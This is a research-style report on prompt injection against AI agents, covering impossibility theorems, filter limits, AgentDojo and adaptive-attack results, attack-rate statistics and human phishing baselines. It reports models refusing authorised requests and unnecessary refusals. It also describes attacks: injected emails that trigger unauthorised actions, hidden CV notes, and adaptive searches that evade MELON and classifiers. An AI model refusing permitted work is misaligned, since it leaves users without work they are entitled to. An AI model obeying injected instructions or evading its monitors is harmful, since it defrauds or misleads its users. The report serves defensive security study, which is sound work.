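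Almost all of the improvement came from refusing unauthorised requests. Even if the surrounding software had blocked every unauthorised action, the share of pairs with two right answers would have risen only to 63%, because software cannot make a model carry out a request that it has declined. Siu and colleagues examined 500 failures on authorised requests. In 22% of them, the model refused, citing the sensitivity of the material without mentioning who was allowed to see it. In another 12%, it cited a missing permission that the software had never reported as missing. Some of the remaining failures came from limits in the test. None of these errors follows from the theorem, since the models had the information they needed, and better models could avoid them.

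Siu and colleagues also examined four open-source programs for running agents, all related to the popular OpenClaw. None of them gave the model a stable identifier for the sender or a list of the user's permissions. Much of the ambiguity in these products therefore comes from an engineering decision. OpenClaw's developers made that decision deliberately because they assumed a personal assistant serves one trusted person.

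Author labels and permission lists, like CaMeL's checks, would still let through requests from a dishonest colleague with the right permissions, so an agent would be unable to tell some manipulative requests from honest ones.

### People and fixed prohibitions

The proof does not depend on the agent being a machine. A personnel clerk who received the refund email and had no way to check it would also send the details with some probability *q*, and the same two error rates would follow. The essay on Schneier on Security describes a caller in the 1990s and 2000s who claimed to be a police officer and persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees. The managers had long experience of ordinary life, but they could not see who was calling.

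People often do better than the theorem might suggest because they can get more evidence. According to the essay, a drive-through worker who is unsure stops to ask the boss, while a language model tends to make the decision itself. Asking changes what the worker observes, so the worker no longer has to choose between two situations that look the same. A developer can give an agent the same option, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacked assistant did not have. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect agents to do better or worse than people. Any difference must come from what each can check and how well each uses what it knows.

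The theorem also allows complete safety against a particular harm. If ordinary code enforces a rule that the assistant may never email bank details, *q* is 0 and no story can change that. But the rule also blocks every legitimate request to email them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make this objection to isolation designs such as CaMeL, which they say would lead an agent to ignore a department head's genuine approval when it arrives in an email.

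How much a prohibition reduces an agent's usefulness depends on how often the forbidden action would have been right. If accounts staff can look up bank details in their own system, nobody needs the assistant to email those details, and forbidding it sacrifices almost no usefulness. The theorem does not apply in this case, because there is no state *w*⁺ in which sending the details is appropriate. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests, reduces usefulness more noticeably. Willison quotes the company's head of security, Dane Stuckey, as saying that the mode involves "some tradeoffs on functionality and utility" that are worthwhile for people at elevated risk. Whether a prohibition is worth the lost usefulness depends on the harm a breach would do.

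### Role confusion and shared processing

Many successful injections exploit role confusion, not missing evidence. The model judges who is speaking by how the text sounds instead of by its tag. To measure the effect, Ye and colleagues put real user text inside tool-output tags. Across four models, their classifiers still gave the text an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, and never more than 20% of being tool output.

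Style also had a large effect on behaviour. In one experiment, hostile text that imitated the way a model writes its own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time. When the researchers reworded the text to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell to 10%.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could resist an injection. It could recognise that the text came from a web page and so has no authority, or it could recognise a type of attack from its training. They conclude that current models rely on the second, which leaves them open to unfamiliar attacks. This also makes them less useful, because a model that has learned to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious will treat its user's requests the same way.

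Role confusion is a flaw of today's models. Ye and colleagues used their classifiers on only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, but the attack that imitated a model's reasoning also succeeded between 17% and 52% of the time on three versions of GPT-5. These results don't show that a future model must have the same flaw. Fixing it would stop many attacks, including some that rely on fake user messages. It would not solve the problem of the refund request, because a model can correctly identify an email as external and still be unable to determine whether the department head approved the refund.

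Pant, Lohani and Kumar argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) that the architecture is part of the problem. They want models to have what they call semantic-faithful control, which means that a model's decisions about using tools should depend on what outside text means and never on how its author encoded it. They prove that no mechanism inside a model can guarantee this if the model processes trusted and untrusted text together.

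One step of the proof concerns how well anything could identify the source of a piece of text from the model's internal representation of it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − *TV*),

where *TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text have the same distribution of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. A *TV* of 0.9 would mean an error rate of at least 5%. At the model's input some overlap is certain, because the word "send" has the same representation whoever wrote it. In later layers, where the model combines each word with its context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of proving it. The measurements by Ye and colleagues make that assumption reasonable for the models they tested.

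Training also covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can encode the same meaning in endless ways, so training alone cannot guarantee immunity. A model without a guarantee may still resist nearly every attack in practice. Pant and colleagues list designs to which their theorem does not apply. A model could process trusted and untrusted text separately, or have built-in barriers that keep untrusted text from influencing its decisions. A developer could also let a program outside the model decide whether to allow each tool call.

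Their result concerns a type of model, while Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's concerns any agent. The two results are independent. A model with perfect semantic-faithful control would respond the same way to two emails with the same meaning, so it would treat the honest and dishonest refund requests alike.

### Limits on filters

A developer can put a filter in front of the model, instead of changing the model, to rewrite dangerous prompts into safe ones. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a filter cannot both leave safe prompts unchanged and make every prompt safe if it is continuous, meaning that it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways.

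To see why, imagine prompts arranged along a line in order of danger, with those below a threshold counting as safe and the rest as unsafe. The filter leaves safe prompts unchanged, including those just below the threshold. Because the filter is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at the threshold unchanged. That prompt is unsafe, so the filter has failed to make it safe.

A computer has checked the proof, but the basic theorem shows only that at least one borderline prompt gets through. To show that clearly dangerous prompts also get through, the proof must assume that danger rises steeply enough near the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues point out that the theorem does not cover filters that simply reject some prompts, changes to the model, checks on its output or human review.

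*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove a limit on filters that reject harmful prompts. It assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. Under this assumption, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The attacker hides the harmful request in a puzzle that looks like the random variation in ordinary prompts. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle, while the filter stops too early to find the request.

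The theorem is about prompts that elicit harmful content, but a filter on an office assistant's incoming mail is in a similar position. Developers usually make filters much smaller than the models they protect, to save money and avoid delays. The cryptographers conclude that an AI system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment".

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that the results should hold for any alignment system that uses filters, including future ones. The theorem is narrower. It shows that for every fast filter, some possible model will defeat it, so a fast filter could still protect other models. Ball and colleagues said in 2025 that the model in their proof might behave in a contrived way. The revised version, Ball, Gluch and colleagues' *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), replies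 that a filter from an outside party has to work whatever is inside the model, and that real models have shown comparably strange behaviour.

This theorem does not cover filters with as much computing power as the model. A second theorem covers filters on a model's output, even those that run for longer than the model. It assumes that the harm is hard to recognise from the output, as with a business plan whose bad effects appear only later. Ball and colleagues note that where harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. The theorems are an obstacle to relying on a small model to judge whether a message is honest, but not to checks that ordinary code can do easily, such as whether an email containing bank details is going to an outside address.

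### OpenAI's forecast

Some developers have reached a similar conclusion from experience. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a browser with an agent that can click and type as its user would. OpenAI wrote that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging" and that it expects attackers to keep adapting. But it also expected to reduce the risk substantially by finding attacks before outsiders do and training the agent against them.

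This is a forecast about an arms race, and OpenAI's example differs from the one in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof. An AI attacker that OpenAI had trained to look for weaknesses planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The agent already had enough evidence to avoid this mistake, because the user had asked for something else, and a better model could avoid it every time.

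OpenAI's advice to users comes closer to addressing the problem in the proof. OpenAI warns against telling an agent to review all of one's email and take whatever action is needed, and recommends giving it specific tasks. An agent with a specific task can judge more requests by what the user said rather than by what a stranger claims. The office assistant's instruction to deal with routine requests is the kind of broad instruction OpenAI warns against.

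## Measuring practical robustness by attack

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem does not show how often outside attackers succeed against a real product. Developers estimate that rate by red-teaming, which means attacking the agent themselves or paying others to do so. A test needs tasks for the agent, goals for the attacker, a limit on the attacker's attempts, and a way to score both whether attacks succeed and whether the agent still does its job. Changing only the attacker can raise the measured attack success rate from about 1% to above 95%.

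### How AgentDojo works

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs user tasks with attacker goals. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues describe the first version in *AgentDojo* (2024). It had 97 tasks and 27 goals across four simulated settings, and paired each task with every goal in its setting. The office setting had 40 tasks and 6 goals, which made 240 pairs. Slack had 105 pairs, travel 140 and banking 144, for a total of 629. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of pairs at more than 900.

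One office test pairs a user who asks how many appointments they have today with an attacker who wants the agent to email out a security code for the user's Facebook account. The testing software fills a mock mailbox, calendar and file store with invented data. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls needed to complete it, so the software can hide the attack text somewhere the agent will look. After the agent finishes, one short program checks whether it answered the user's question, and another checks whether it sent the code.

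AgentDojo produces three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. A developer who published only the attack success rate could get a perfect score with an agent that refused every request.

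An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it is incompetent. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests, which shows whether it can carry them out.

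Debenedetti and colleagues score results with ordinary code because text that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge. But simple code also makes mistakes, as in another benchmark that counts an attack as successful if a particular word appears in the model's answer. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, checked 1,024 such answers by hand and found 67 false alarms, many of them because the word was part of a longer one, as "cat" is part of "indicate". They switched to nine verdicts from three models, all of which had to agree, and made no mistakes on the same answers.

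### What the attacker wants

An average success rate across attackers' goals can hide the results that matter most. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives separate results for five goals. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was to steal and delete the user's largest files and demand a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rates differed widely between goals. Attempts to make the agent download and run a malicious program had a high success rate and were highly dangerous, because such a program can enable many other attacks.

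Suppose a company tests its AI office assistant against two attack goals, each tried equally often. Attackers get it to send a silly email 90% of the time, which does $10 of damage each time, and to reveal bank details 5% of the time, which does $10,000. The average success rate is 47.5%. A new filter that stops every silly email cuts this rate to 2.5%, but the expected damage from one attempt at each goal falls only from $509 to $500.

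The list of goals also needs to include subtle ones. Many tests use injected instructions to abandon the task and do something unrelated, which a well-trained model may recognise as suspicious. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses injections designed to produce something close to the right answer. In one example, a user wants an announcement for a workshop that starts at 10 a.m., and the injection is an instruction to write the same announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m.

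Gong and colleagues tried this on Meta-SecAlign-70B, the specially trained Llama model that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested. With three tries per case, conventional injections succeeded in 3.2% of cases. Injections that asked for a plausible but incorrect answer succeeded in 36.7%, and those that asked for a harmful addition or action succeeded in 18.4%. Gong and colleagues wrote all the attacks in advance and did not tailor them to any model, so the large difference came from the choice of goals. For the office assistant, a plausible but incorrect answer would be a reply that is correct except for the account number.

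### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In a fixed test, every agent faces the same list of attacks, usually ones that worked on earlier models. Such a test takes few resources to run and is easy to repeat. But developers may have trained their models on similar attacks, and a real attacker who fails will try something else. To imitate this, testers use adaptive attacks, which target a particular defence and change after each failure.

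CAISI compared existing attacks with new ones on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK's AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, and tested them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings without being adapted to them.

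Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Earlier tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They automated their attacks with a program that repeatedly writes several texts, tries them on the target, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

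Prompt sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against this and a similar defence as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful text presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, and repeating the user's request does not prevent that kind of attack.

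Filters that scan text for injections did little better. Three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. The attacking program had access to each filter's confidence score for whether a text was malicious, which most real attackers would not have. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

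Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker too. The MELON defence runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an injection. The adaptive search succeeded 76% of the time when it had no information about this design. When the researchers gave the attacking program a description of how MELON worked, it found texts that triggered the harmful call only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

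More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. In a selection of cases, at least one person found a working attack every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the people, since there were many of them and only one program. But people can still break a defence that survives an automated search.

Nasr and colleagues used different tests on different defences, so their figures cannot be used to rank the 12 defences. They conclude more generally that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. Failing to break a defence is informative only if the testers tried hard.

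### Training against adaptive attacks

Meta-SecAlign, one of the 12 defences, had an attack success rate of 2% on fixed attacks and 96% on adaptive ones. Sizhe Chen, who had led the work on Meta-SecAlign, then investigated the failure with colleagues. In October 2026 they published SecPO, which corrects two faults in Meta-SecAlign's training.

Meta-SecAlign was trained on simple attacks written in advance. SecPO instead searches for strong attacks during training. For each example, an attacking model proposes eight injections, observes how the current version of the target responds, and improves the best one. It repeats this 30 times, for a total of 240 tries, and the target then trains on the strongest injection.

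The other fault was less obvious. Developers who retrain a model usually penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour, so that it does not lose its other skills. In Meta-SecAlign's training, the penalty also applied when the model read an injection, and the original model's behaviour in that case was to obey. SecPO keeps the model close to a different target:

target(response | text with injection) = original(response | same text without injection).

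The model should respond to the text as the original model would have without the injection. The researchers can calculate that response because they added the injections themselves and still have the clean text.

Chen and colleagues ran the search on a small Llama model, then used the resulting attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open model. They tested it with three adaptive attacks not used in training. A case counts as broken if any attempt succeeds.

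| Adaptive attack | Tries per case | Qwen without defence | With Meta-SecAlign training | With SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, which mutates the best texts | 800 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| TAP, which explores a tree of variations | 800 | 100.0% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| PISmith, an attacking model trained by trial and error | 10 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| Genetic search in AgentDojo | 800 | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

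The highest success rate of the three attacks was 13.3% against SecPO and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The model remained as useful as before, completing 90.7% of AgentDojo's tasks compared with 89.7% without the training. Under the genetic search, stronger training attacks alone reduced the success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new target reduced it to 13.3%.

This is good evidence that training can make a model much harder to manipulate, even by attackers who adapt. However, the AgentDojo figure is imprecise. Attacks succeeded in 7 of 80 cases, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 17%. SecPO also raised the average cost of a successful attack only from about $6 to $35, which is too little to deter most thieves who expect to steal a salary payment.

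The surviving attacks often looked like social engineering, presenting an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. On another benchmark, the model still completed the user's task correctly in 75 of the 140 successful attacks, so the user might have noticed nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues also assume that the surrounding software tells the model which text to distrust, and that the model should ignore every instruction in that text. But the office assistant is supposed to act on some of the requests in its mail, and nobody has shown that this training would help it choose which ones.

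### From one try to many

Many published attack success rates describe a single try, but an attacker can usually try again. If each try has the same chance *s* of success, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a Trajectory Labs evaluation in which attacks on three Claude models running without additional safeguards succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or about one try in 1,100. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries is 1 − 0.9991^1000, or about 59%.

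Real attack attempts are not independent, because some targets are much harder than others. CAISI repeated its attacks on the five goals 25 times each. If every goal had been equally easy, with a 57% success rate per attempt, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded at least once. On average only 80% did, because some attacks kept failing.

Results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives its scores on a benchmark of very strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan. The last column shows the formula's predictions based on the score for one try.

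| Tries | Measured success rate | Rate if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula therefore usually overestimates the risk to a target picked at random, but it can underestimate the risk to one the attacker picks. If one office assistant in a hundred has a weakness that lets an attack through 9% of the time, and the other 99 never fail, the average success rate is again 0.09%. An attacker who sends 1,000 messages to an assistant chosen at random has about a 1% chance of success. An attacker who knows which assistant has the weakness needs 32 messages for a 95% chance.

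An attacker who sees why a message failed can also write a better one, so later tries may be more likely to succeed. The defender can respond too, by blocking the sender or fixing the fault. A company that wants a realistic estimate has to let its testers make as many tries as an attacker could and revise their attacks between tries, rather than calculate one from the success rate of a single try.

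### What zero successes can show

Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate could still be above zero. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so statisticians use 3/*n* as an approximate upper limit on *p*, with 95% confidence. The limit is 3% after a hundred failed attacks and 0.3% after a thousand.

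In SecPO's results on AgentDojo's fixed test, no attack succeeded in any of the 949 pairs, which gives an upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on the attack success rate. Like any confidence bound from a test, this one does not cover attackers who search for new attacks. When the attacker could adapt and had 800 tries at each case, attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases.

The *n* in the calculation also has to count independent tests. Ten attempts at one scenario provide less evidence than single attempts at ten scenarios, because an agent that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If attempts come in groups of *m*, and the results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, *n* attempts are worth about

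*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0 each attempt counts in full, and with a correlation of 1 each group counts only once.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs evaluation before making auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside a test, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data. Trajectory Labs used the same scenarios to test GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which has a similar safeguard called Auto-review.

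| Agent | Safeguard | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| The same three models, on average | None added | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None added | 19.03% |

If all 720 attempts are independent, the upper limit for a Claude model in auto mode is 3/720, or about 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always had the same result, only the 72 scenarios would count, and the limit would be about 4%. The right limit is probably between these. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the 720 attempts would be equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the limit would be 2.3%.

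How Trajectory Labs developed the attacks matters more than this range. It optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then used them unchanged on the newer ones. The test therefore measured whether attacks on one model carry over to another, whereas an attacker targeting a company that uses Opus 5 would optimise them against Opus 5.

The evaluation also provides little evidence about auto mode, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. The 0.09% success rate without the safeguard corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts, 720 on each of the three models. Auto mode could only improve on that by stopping those two, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Auto-review clearly helped GPT-5.6 Sol, whose 19.03% success rate corresponds to 137 successes in 720 attempts, since it stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

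The comparison between the companies is limited because Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser tools, which lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser products. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode more directly. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions and checked whether auto mode's classifier, the model that reviews each action, blocked them. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and withheld others. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.

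The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Apollo had kept back, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This gain on unseen attacks is encouraging because it means Anthropic had not simply taught the classifier to recognise Apollo's examples. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

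The two results measure different stages of an attack. An injection must first cause the model to attempt a harmful action, and the classifier must then fail to block it. If these failures are independent and have probabilities *a* and *m*, the attack succeeds with probability *a* × *m*. Rates of 0.09% for the model and 7% for the classifier would give about 6 successes in 100,000 tries. But an attacker can look for text that defeats both by making a harmful action appear reasonable. The failures are then not independent, and the product no longer gives the success rate. Nasr and colleagues found that their adaptive attacks still worked against several filters at once.

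Anthropic published these results with a study of how well human reviewers spot dangerous commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) welcomed the figures but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package. Later that month, Rehberger showed that attackers could still defeat auto mode.

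### Challenges open to the public

Public challenges bring in attackers whom the developer did not choose. The assistant in Irarrázaval's email challenge ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and its instructions forbade it to reveal passwords, change its own files, run commands or send data elsewhere in response to anything in an email. All 6,000 or so attempts to extract its secret failed. By the 3/*n* calculation, the upper limit on the attackers' success rate is about 0.05% per email.

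That is an impressive result for one assistant guarding one secret, but it is harder to extend to other assistants. The participants sent about three emails each on average, so most cannot have spent long refining an attack. The rules also explicitly covered the attackers' goal, and the assistant never needed to reveal a password. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's 96.7% success rate came from a more persistent attacker and a less restricted assistant.

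Larger competitions have more targets and offer prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

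In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. Ordinary code usually checked whether the action had been carried out. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant for urgent emails, and a marketing message contains an injected instruction to mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would get a sensible-looking list and miss the deadline.

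Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts, and at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks developed on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but seldom the other way round. This may help explain why attacks optimised against Claude Opus 4.7 worked better against GPT-5.6 Sol than against newer Claude models.

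Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message. Participants could see the whole earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker would have to guess. But the bound holds only if real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the participants, and a few experts disproportionately influenced the results. Each attack was also a single message, so participants could not win the agent's trust over a longer exchange.

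Claude Opus 4.5's results show that an attack success rate means little unless we know how it was measured. Its rate was 0.5% per attempt in the competition, where the total included beginners' failures and rough drafts. On Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks, it was 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for a hundred. A company choosing an agent needs the rate from the test that best matches its own attackers. For the office assistant, which anyone can email as often as they like, that is probably the 63% rate.

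### Results from 2026

Newer models do much better on these tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports figures from the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic's release document on the model's abilities and risks. In July 2026, attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test that allowed 15 tries, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

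The 129 scenarios put an upper limit of about 2.3% on the attack success rate, close to the rate found in Gray Swan's test. Neither figure rules out stronger attacks, but together with the Trajectory Labs results they strongly suggest that training has made a substantial difference. Attackers who rely on the usual kinds of hidden instructions now nearly always fail against the best models.

Some of this resistance may make the model less useful. Chen and colleagues tested Opus 5 on AgentDyn, a set of 60 harmless tasks in which the agent has to change its plans because of what it reads. Opus 5 completed 70.0% of them, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B without any defence. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 is only eight tasks, so it needs confirmation on a larger set. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to unnecessary refusals. They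 do not consider prompt injection solved, partly because of these refusals and partly because attackers are moving from commands to deception.

Testers have begun to keep up with new models. Gray Swan now runs its competition regularly, with six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, and Dziemian and colleagues plan to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes another contest, sponsored by several AI companies, that runs for three weeks and offers large prizes. Participants attack agents in the software that customers use, so the results will also reflect the safeguards around each model.

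## How often people and agents are deceived

A company choosing between an employee and an agent for the same work needs to know how often each fails under attack. The rate at which people fail on the same task under the same attack is the human baseline. A stranger can deceive a person directly, by email or through a misleading website. A person can also fail as an agent's supervisor, by approving a harmful action or trusting a subverted agent's output. Measured failure rates in these roles range from under 2% to over 90%.

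### Phishing at work

The most realistic evidence comes from employers that send simulated phishing emails to their own staff. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, through ten simulated campaigns over eight months. The click rate depended heavily on what the email claimed. When it asked recipients to update an Outlook password, 1.8% clicked, compared with 30.8% when it announced a supposed change to the vacation policy.

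More than half of the employees clicked at least once during the eight months. They needn't have been very careless, since someone with a 10% chance of falling for each email has a 57% chance of falling for at least one of eight emails.

Training made little difference. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course were no less likely to click on a simulated phishing email. Those who received training immediately after clicking had a later failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than employees who received none. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page. Those who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to fail afterwards, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with.

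For *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun of ETH Zurich studied more than 14,000 employees at a large company for 15 months. About a third of them clicked on a phishing email at least once. Training shown after a click did not make employees more resistant, and it may have made them more susceptible.

These figures cannot be compared directly with an agent's attack success rate. A click is often only the first step of an attack, and the employee may still become suspicious at the fake login page. Tests of agents usually count an attack as successful only when the agent carries out the harmful action.

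### Approving an agent's commands

Many agents ask a person for permission before doing something risky. Anthropic tested how well people judge these requests in a study of Claude Code, published in August 2026 alongside the prompt-injection test of auto mode. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a programming environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

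The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. The number of commands that both stopped can be calculated from the published figures.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands and let 110 through. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

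The testers also got worse during a session. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. A reviewer who has just approved 50 harmless commands has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous.

Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show that people are careless. But Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task, which suggests that people review one substantial decision more critically than dozens of small ones. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

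The study has several limits. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and people whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic makes the product that performed better, and it published the results to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how many harmless ones the testers or the classifier would have blocked.

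The 13.6% figure also measures attention more than resistance to deception. The command was clearly dangerous, so a tester only had to notice it. An attacker who gave a plausible reason for running it would probably succeed at least as often.

Records of real use suggest the same thing. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, assessing how much harm each involved and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

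### Users of a subverted agent

A user whose agent has already fallen for an attack may see only a sensible-looking answer, whereas a supervisor shown a dangerous command can at least see the command itself. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied the user's situation with 303 people, who worked with agents on realistic tasks in nine scenarios, including hiring, healthcare and software development. In a typical attack, the participant has to choose the best job applicant with the agent's help, and one applicant's CV contains a hidden note that makes the agent recommend that applicant.

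Only 8.6% of the participants (about 26 people) perceived an attack, and 2.7% (about eight) identified it correctly. Yet 75.3% felt confident that they could recognise the risks of AI. Li and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious of an unexpected email from a stranger, but because they have chosen to delegate work to an agent, they mostly check whether it has finished.

Expertise did not reliably help. In some scenarios, people with technical backgrounds were more susceptible than others. Li and colleagues attribute this to experts trusting the agent's process and paying less attention to the content. People who habitually doubted and checked noticed more attacks. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent, but they worked better when they interrupted the task and made checking easy.

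The study measures how often a person catches an agent's mistake, which matters to any company that relies on its users to do so. The 8.6% figure does not show how often people would be fooled if they did the agent's job themselves. Someone reading the CVs without an agent would probably never see the hidden note, or would find it strange.

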